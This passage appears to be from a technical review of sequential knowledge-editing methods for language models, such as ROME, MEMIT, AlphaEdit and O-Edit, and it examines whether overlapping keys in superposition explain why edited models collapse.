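Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*, come closer to this test. They used MEMIT to make two edits to GPT-J. When both edits concerned the same subject, the cosine similarity of their keys was close to 1, and the first edit succeeded much less often than when the subjects were different. In longer sequences of edits with ROME, MEMIT and a related method, PMET, the first edit also did much worse when the last edit concerned the same subject.

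This is good evidence that nearly identical keys cause edits to fail. Duan and colleagues used ordinary cosine similarity, not the whitened version, but whitening makes no difference when two keys are identical.

However, a repeated subject is a special case. The first edit also suffered when MEMIT made both edits in a single batch, where no later edit could overwrite it. *MEMIT-Merge* (2025) attributes this to the two edits requiring the matrix to return different values for the same key, which no matrix can do. Two different subjects with slightly overlapping keys don't have this problem, and most pairs in Hu and colleagues' sample are of this kind. Duan and colleagues' comparison doesn't show whether many small overlaps together cause the same kind of failure.

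## Whether overlap explains the failure, and what follows for ROME and MEMIT

An editing method can reduce interference in three ways, which become visible when the interference formula is squared:

‖Σᵢ p(kᵢ, kⱼ) δᵢ‖² = Σᵢ Σₘ p(kᵢ, kⱼ) p(kₘ, kⱼ) (δᵢ · δₘ)

Interference with fact j is small if little leaks from each edit (small p), if the residuals δ are short, or if the residuals point in different directions and so don't accumulate. Hu and colleagues' explanation concerns p. Later studies have intervened on all three, which tests the explanation better than measuring overlap in unedited models does.

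In *DeltaEdit*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2025) derived a similar expansion and also measured interference during editing, which Hu and colleagues had not done. For each edited fact, they took the squared length of the total change to its value and subtracted the part due to the fact's own edit. The average of this difference rose as they made more edits to GPT-2 XL and Llama 3 8B, and past a certain level the success rate dropped sharply. This fits the interference account, but almost anything that gets worse with each edit would show the same correlation.

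### Reducing the leakage

AlphaEdit, which Fang and colleagues introduced in 2024, protects keys from ordinary text by confining each update to directions those keys hardly use. It also adds the keys of past edits to the covariance term, much as the two-key example did, so that later edits disturb earlier ones less.

On GPT-2 XL, Cao and colleagues found much less average leakage between edits with AlphaEdit than with MEMIT. They averaged signed values, so some positive and negative leakage may have cancelled out. After 3,000 CounterFact edits, the model's top answer was the new one for 85.9% of edits with AlphaEdit and 25.7% with MEMIT. Hu and colleagues' account predicts this difference. But AlphaEdit also degrades as edits accumulate, so Cao and colleagues concluded that reducing leakage is not enough.

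### Solving for all the edits together

Liu and colleagues' sequential update gives the same matrix as one joint solution. They also sort editing methods into three main classes and prove, for each class, an upper bound on how much the weight matrix can grow over t edits, assuming keys and residuals stay bounded.

| Class | Keys the update protects | Bound on weight growth |
|---|---|---|
| History-agnostic (ROME, MEMIT) | Ordinary text | Proportional to t |
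| History-regularised (AlphaEdit) | Ordinary text and past edits | Proportional to 1 + log t |
| Batch-equivalent | Ordinary text and past edits | Constant |

A one-dimensional example from their proof shows where the three rates come from. Suppose every key is 1, ordinary text has a weight of 1, and every edit has the same residual r.

- A history-agnostic editor adds r/2 each time, for a total of tr/2.
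- A history-regularised editor divides each new residual by a growing number, adding r/2, then r/3, then r/4. This sum grows like log t.
- The joint solution is tr/(t + 1), which never exceeds r.

Methods that trim or project each update after the editor computes it are still subject to that editor's bound. In the experiments, trimming delayed the collapse of a history-agnostic editor by only a few hundred edits.

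The last two classes in the table protect the same keys, so for a given set of keys they leak the same fraction of each residual. Their residuals differ because the batch-equivalent update subtracts the effect of earlier edits on the new key, while the history-regularised update, as the paper writes it, does not. The two updates are algebraically identical if the targets are fixed and the editor measures each residual on the current matrix.

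The two classes behave differently in practice, which bears on whether overlap causes the failure. With the history-regularised version of MEMIT, the weights grew dramatically at around 6,000 edits and performance fell sharply. The batch-equivalent version, MEMIT-BE, kept working through all 10,000 edits. Both protect the same keys, so the difference probably comes from how they compute targets and residuals, not from how much the keys overlap.

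The table shows MEMIT-BE's results on Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, with one CounterFact edit at a time. MMLU is a test of general knowledge.

| Edits | Success (%) | Success on rephrased prompts (%) | Locality (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 98.8 | 54.4 | 11.3 | 72.5 |
| 5,000 | 95.7 | 51.6 | 9.9 | 72.5 |
| 10,000 | 91.3 | 49.0 | 8.8 | 70.5 |

The locality scores are very low but hard to interpret. The paper defines locality as the share of unrelated prompts for which the original output is still the model's top answer. By that definition, an unedited model should score 100%. Yet on Llama 3 8B, an editor that leaves the weights unchanged and stores edits in a separate memory scored 21.6%. The metric therefore probably checks for the dataset's answer, which the model often doesn't rank first even before editing.

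Liu and colleagues give no pre-edit score for Qwen3-8B, so the table shows only that locality fell by about a fifth between 1,000 and 10,000 edits. On Llama 3 8B, the batch-equivalent version of AlphaEdit scored 20.8% after 10,000 edits, close to the apparent maximum.

The fall in success from 98.8% to 91.3% is some of the best evidence for Hu and colleagues' explanation. With fixed keys and targets, the joint solution does not depend on the order of the edits, so later edits cannot be overwriting earlier ones. Thousands of overlapping keys probably require conflicting changes to the same weights, and MEMIT's soft penalty produces a compromise between them. Liu and colleagues also warn that separately chosen targets can be hard to reconcile in a joint solution when their representations overlap.

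In practice, rounding errors limit the equivalence. They build up if the editor keeps updating the same matrix inverse. In 32-bit arithmetic, this version reached only 81.2% success after 10,000 edits. Recomputing the weights from the original matrix each time avoided this drop in success.

The guarantee also extends to several layers only if their objectives are independent, and in standard MEMIT they are not. With this dependence included, true batch editing reached 92.1% success on Qwen3-8B. Sequential editing reached 89.7% with targets from the original model and 93.8% with targets from the current one. Sequential editing therefore still works well, but it no longer reproduces the joint solution exactly.

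### The feedback between values and weights

The constant bound depends on residuals staying bounded, and in ordinary sequential editing they don't. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, describe a feedback loop that makes them grow. When C is the identity matrix, a ROME edit replaces the part of the matrix that acts on the key k and leaves the rest alone. Pythagoras' theorem then gives

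‖Wₙ‖² = ‖Wₙ₋₁‖² + (‖v_new‖² − ‖v_old‖²) / ‖k‖²

where v_old is the value the matrix returned before the edit and v_new is the value it returns afterwards. The matrix grows whenever the new value is longer than the old one.

The researchers found that both values get longer as the matrix grows, and that the new one does so faster. Longer values in turn enlarge the matrix. If this relationship holds throughout, the matrix grows exponentially, as it roughly did when they edited Llama 3 8B and GPT-J with MEMIT.

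Their remedy, norm anchoring, takes one line of code. They make some trial edits on the unedited model and record the typical length of the new values. During editing, they rescale every new value to this length without changing its direction. The benefit doesn't seem to come from weaker edits. In a test of 1,000 edits, each made on a fresh model, rescaling left MEMIT's success rate unchanged and raised AlphaEdit's by one percentage point.

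Combining this remedy with AlphaEdit lets us compare leakage and size. The table shows how many CounterFact edits Llama 3 8B received before its performance collapsed.

| Editor | Without rescaling | With rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 400 | 1,500 |
| AlphaEdit | 4,000 | No collapse in about 21,000 |

Rescaling alone lets MEMIT make almost four times as many edits. Switching from MEMIT to AlphaEdit, which leaks less, gives a tenfold improvement. Combining the two changes works far better than either alone. Leakage therefore matters a great deal, but an editor that controls only leakage still fails early.

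With rescaling, Llama 3 8B ranked the new answer above the old one for 98.0% of edits after the full set of 20,877. This result probably also depends on AlphaEdit, since MEMIT with rescaling collapsed long before that point. However, specificity, which measures whether the model still ranks the right answer higher for neighbouring subjects, fell from 89.8% to 60.4%. Collapsed models score about 50%, which is chance level, so the model lost roughly three-quarters of its margin over chance. Rescaling keeps the model working, but a lot of interference with neighbouring facts remains.

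The 2025 paper that introduced ENCORE, another editor for long sequences of edits, also attributes the failure to growth of the edited weights. It describes a second problem, which is that the search for each new value overfits the edited fact.

### Stopping the residuals from adding up

Cai and Cao point out that training in ROME and MEMIT determines only the value, so it cannot remove the overlap between two keys. It can, however, produce values whose residuals point in different directions.

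Their method, O-Edit, penalises similarity between a new residual and the directions of earlier updates. A stricter version, O-Edit+, removes the shared component completely. Both also steer updates away from the directions in which training on Wikipedia text would change the weights, to protect the model's existing knowledge.

Making residuals perpendicular does not reduce leakage, but it does change how the leaks add up. The dot products between different residuals become zero, which leaves

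‖Σᵢ p(kᵢ, kⱼ) δᵢ‖² = Σᵢ p(kᵢ, kⱼ)² ‖δᵢ‖²

Perpendicular residuals thus guarantee the square-root growth that random directions would give on average.

O-Edit+ also makes the total weight change smaller, which could have explained its success. Cai and Cao tested this by shrinking MEMIT's changes to about the same size in four other ways: training each value for fewer steps, deleting random entries, removing random directions, and scaling down every update. After 1,500 CounterFact edits to Mistral-7B, these four versions had reliability of 0.18 to 0.22 and locality of 0.04 to 0.09, compared with 0.61 and 0.53 for O-Edit+. This shows that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size.

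Cai and Cao also found a link between leakage and the size of the change each edit makes. Under MEMIT, each edit had to make a larger change than the last to counteract what earlier edits had done to its key. These larger changes disturbed other facts more. With O-Edit, the changes stayed small.

But the number of dimensions limits perpendicular residuals just as it limits perpendicular keys. Values in Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B have 4,096 entries, so at most 4,096 residuals can be mutually perpendicular. Cao and colleagues, who include both creators of O-Edit, relax the constraint in DeltaEdit. They apply it only when past edits interfere unusually strongly with the new key, and they never reserve more than three-quarters of the dimensions for past edits.

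DeltaEdit combines this with AlphaEdit's protection of keys. After 3,000 edits to GPT-2 XL, its success rate was 93.8%, compared with 85.9% for AlphaEdit alone. The residuals could not all have been perpendicular, because GPT-2 XL's values have only 1,600 entries. Partial separation evidently helps. The gain on Llama 3 8B was larger, though the paper's text and table give different figures for it.

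### Is overlap the fundamental reason?

Before editing, Llama 3 8B has the same dimensions, facts and superposition whichever method will edit it, yet it collapses after 400 edits with one method and survives about 21,000 with another. Overlap in the original model can't explain this difference. Predicting when an edited model will fail also requires knowing which keys the editor protects, how it sets the length of each value, and whether the residuals line up.

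Hu and colleagues can reasonably reply that all these methods manage the consequences of overlap without removing it. The exponential growth from the feedback loop, for example, needs some overlap to start. If an edit leaked nothing onto any other key, the model would process each new subject exactly as it did before editing, and the search would find the same value as on the original model. The weights could still grow a little with each edit, but the values would not grow with them.

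The remaining damage also fits the account in "Knowledge in Superposition". Rescaling preserves the edits but not the neighbouring facts. Solving for the edits jointly removes the effect of order but still loses some edits as their number grows. We would expect both results if an editing method can move interference but not remove it, though neither shows that overlap caused all of the loss.

Calling overlap "fundamental" is therefore reasonable if it means that repeated ROME edits would do no collateral damage without overlap. But the word could mislead readers into thinking that overlap sets the number of edits a model can take. The limit of a few hundred edits that motivated Hu and colleagues' paper came mostly from the update rules.

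### What to change in ROME and MEMIT

The most direct fix is the batch-equivalent update, which recomputes the weights from the original matrix after each edit. Liu and colleagues derive versions of it for MEMIT, AlphaEdit and EMMET (the batch version of ROME). The extra storage it needs doesn't grow with the number of edits. An editing method that can't do this should at least protect past keys and control the length of new values, since the two measures work much better together.

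This doesn't solve every problem with editing. After just the first 1,000 edits, MEMIT-BE gave the new answer on only 54% of rephrased CounterFact prompts, so accumulated interference is unlikely to be the main reason for that weakness. Liu and colleagues also note that edited models often produce the new answer but can't reason from it.

Because Hu and colleagues blame superposition, one of their recommendations is to edit larger or sparser models, which should have less of it. None of the editing experiments above tests this properly, because none applies the same method to several sizes of one model family. The rough comparison available points the other way. After 3,000 MEMIT edits, GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, still gave the new answer for 25.7% of them, while Llama 3 8B gave it for none. Cao and colleagues suggest that Llama 3's weights have a smaller range of values, which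 makes the model more sensitive to accumulated changes. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence about size itself, but it does show that a larger model is not always easier to edit.

The other recommendation is to split the model's representations into separate features and edit those. In principle this could avoid the counting argument, which applies to a single linear matrix. An edit that takes effect only when a particular feature is active need not affect every key that overlaps slightly with the edited one.

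It is hard to find a feature that is active for every phrasing of a fact and for nothing else. The trigger in GRACE, an older method, is too narrow. GRACE leaves the weights alone and replaces the model's internal activity only when the input closely matches a stored key. In Liu and colleagues' tests on Llama 3 8B, GRACE had 100% success and no apparent loss of locality after 10,000 edits, but it gave the new answer on only 13.8% of rephrased prompts. The batch-equivalent version of AlphaEdit did so on 71.4%. MEMOIR, which uses sparse activations to assign edits to different parts of an added memory, did so on 40.2% of rephrased prompts and 78.1% of the original ones.
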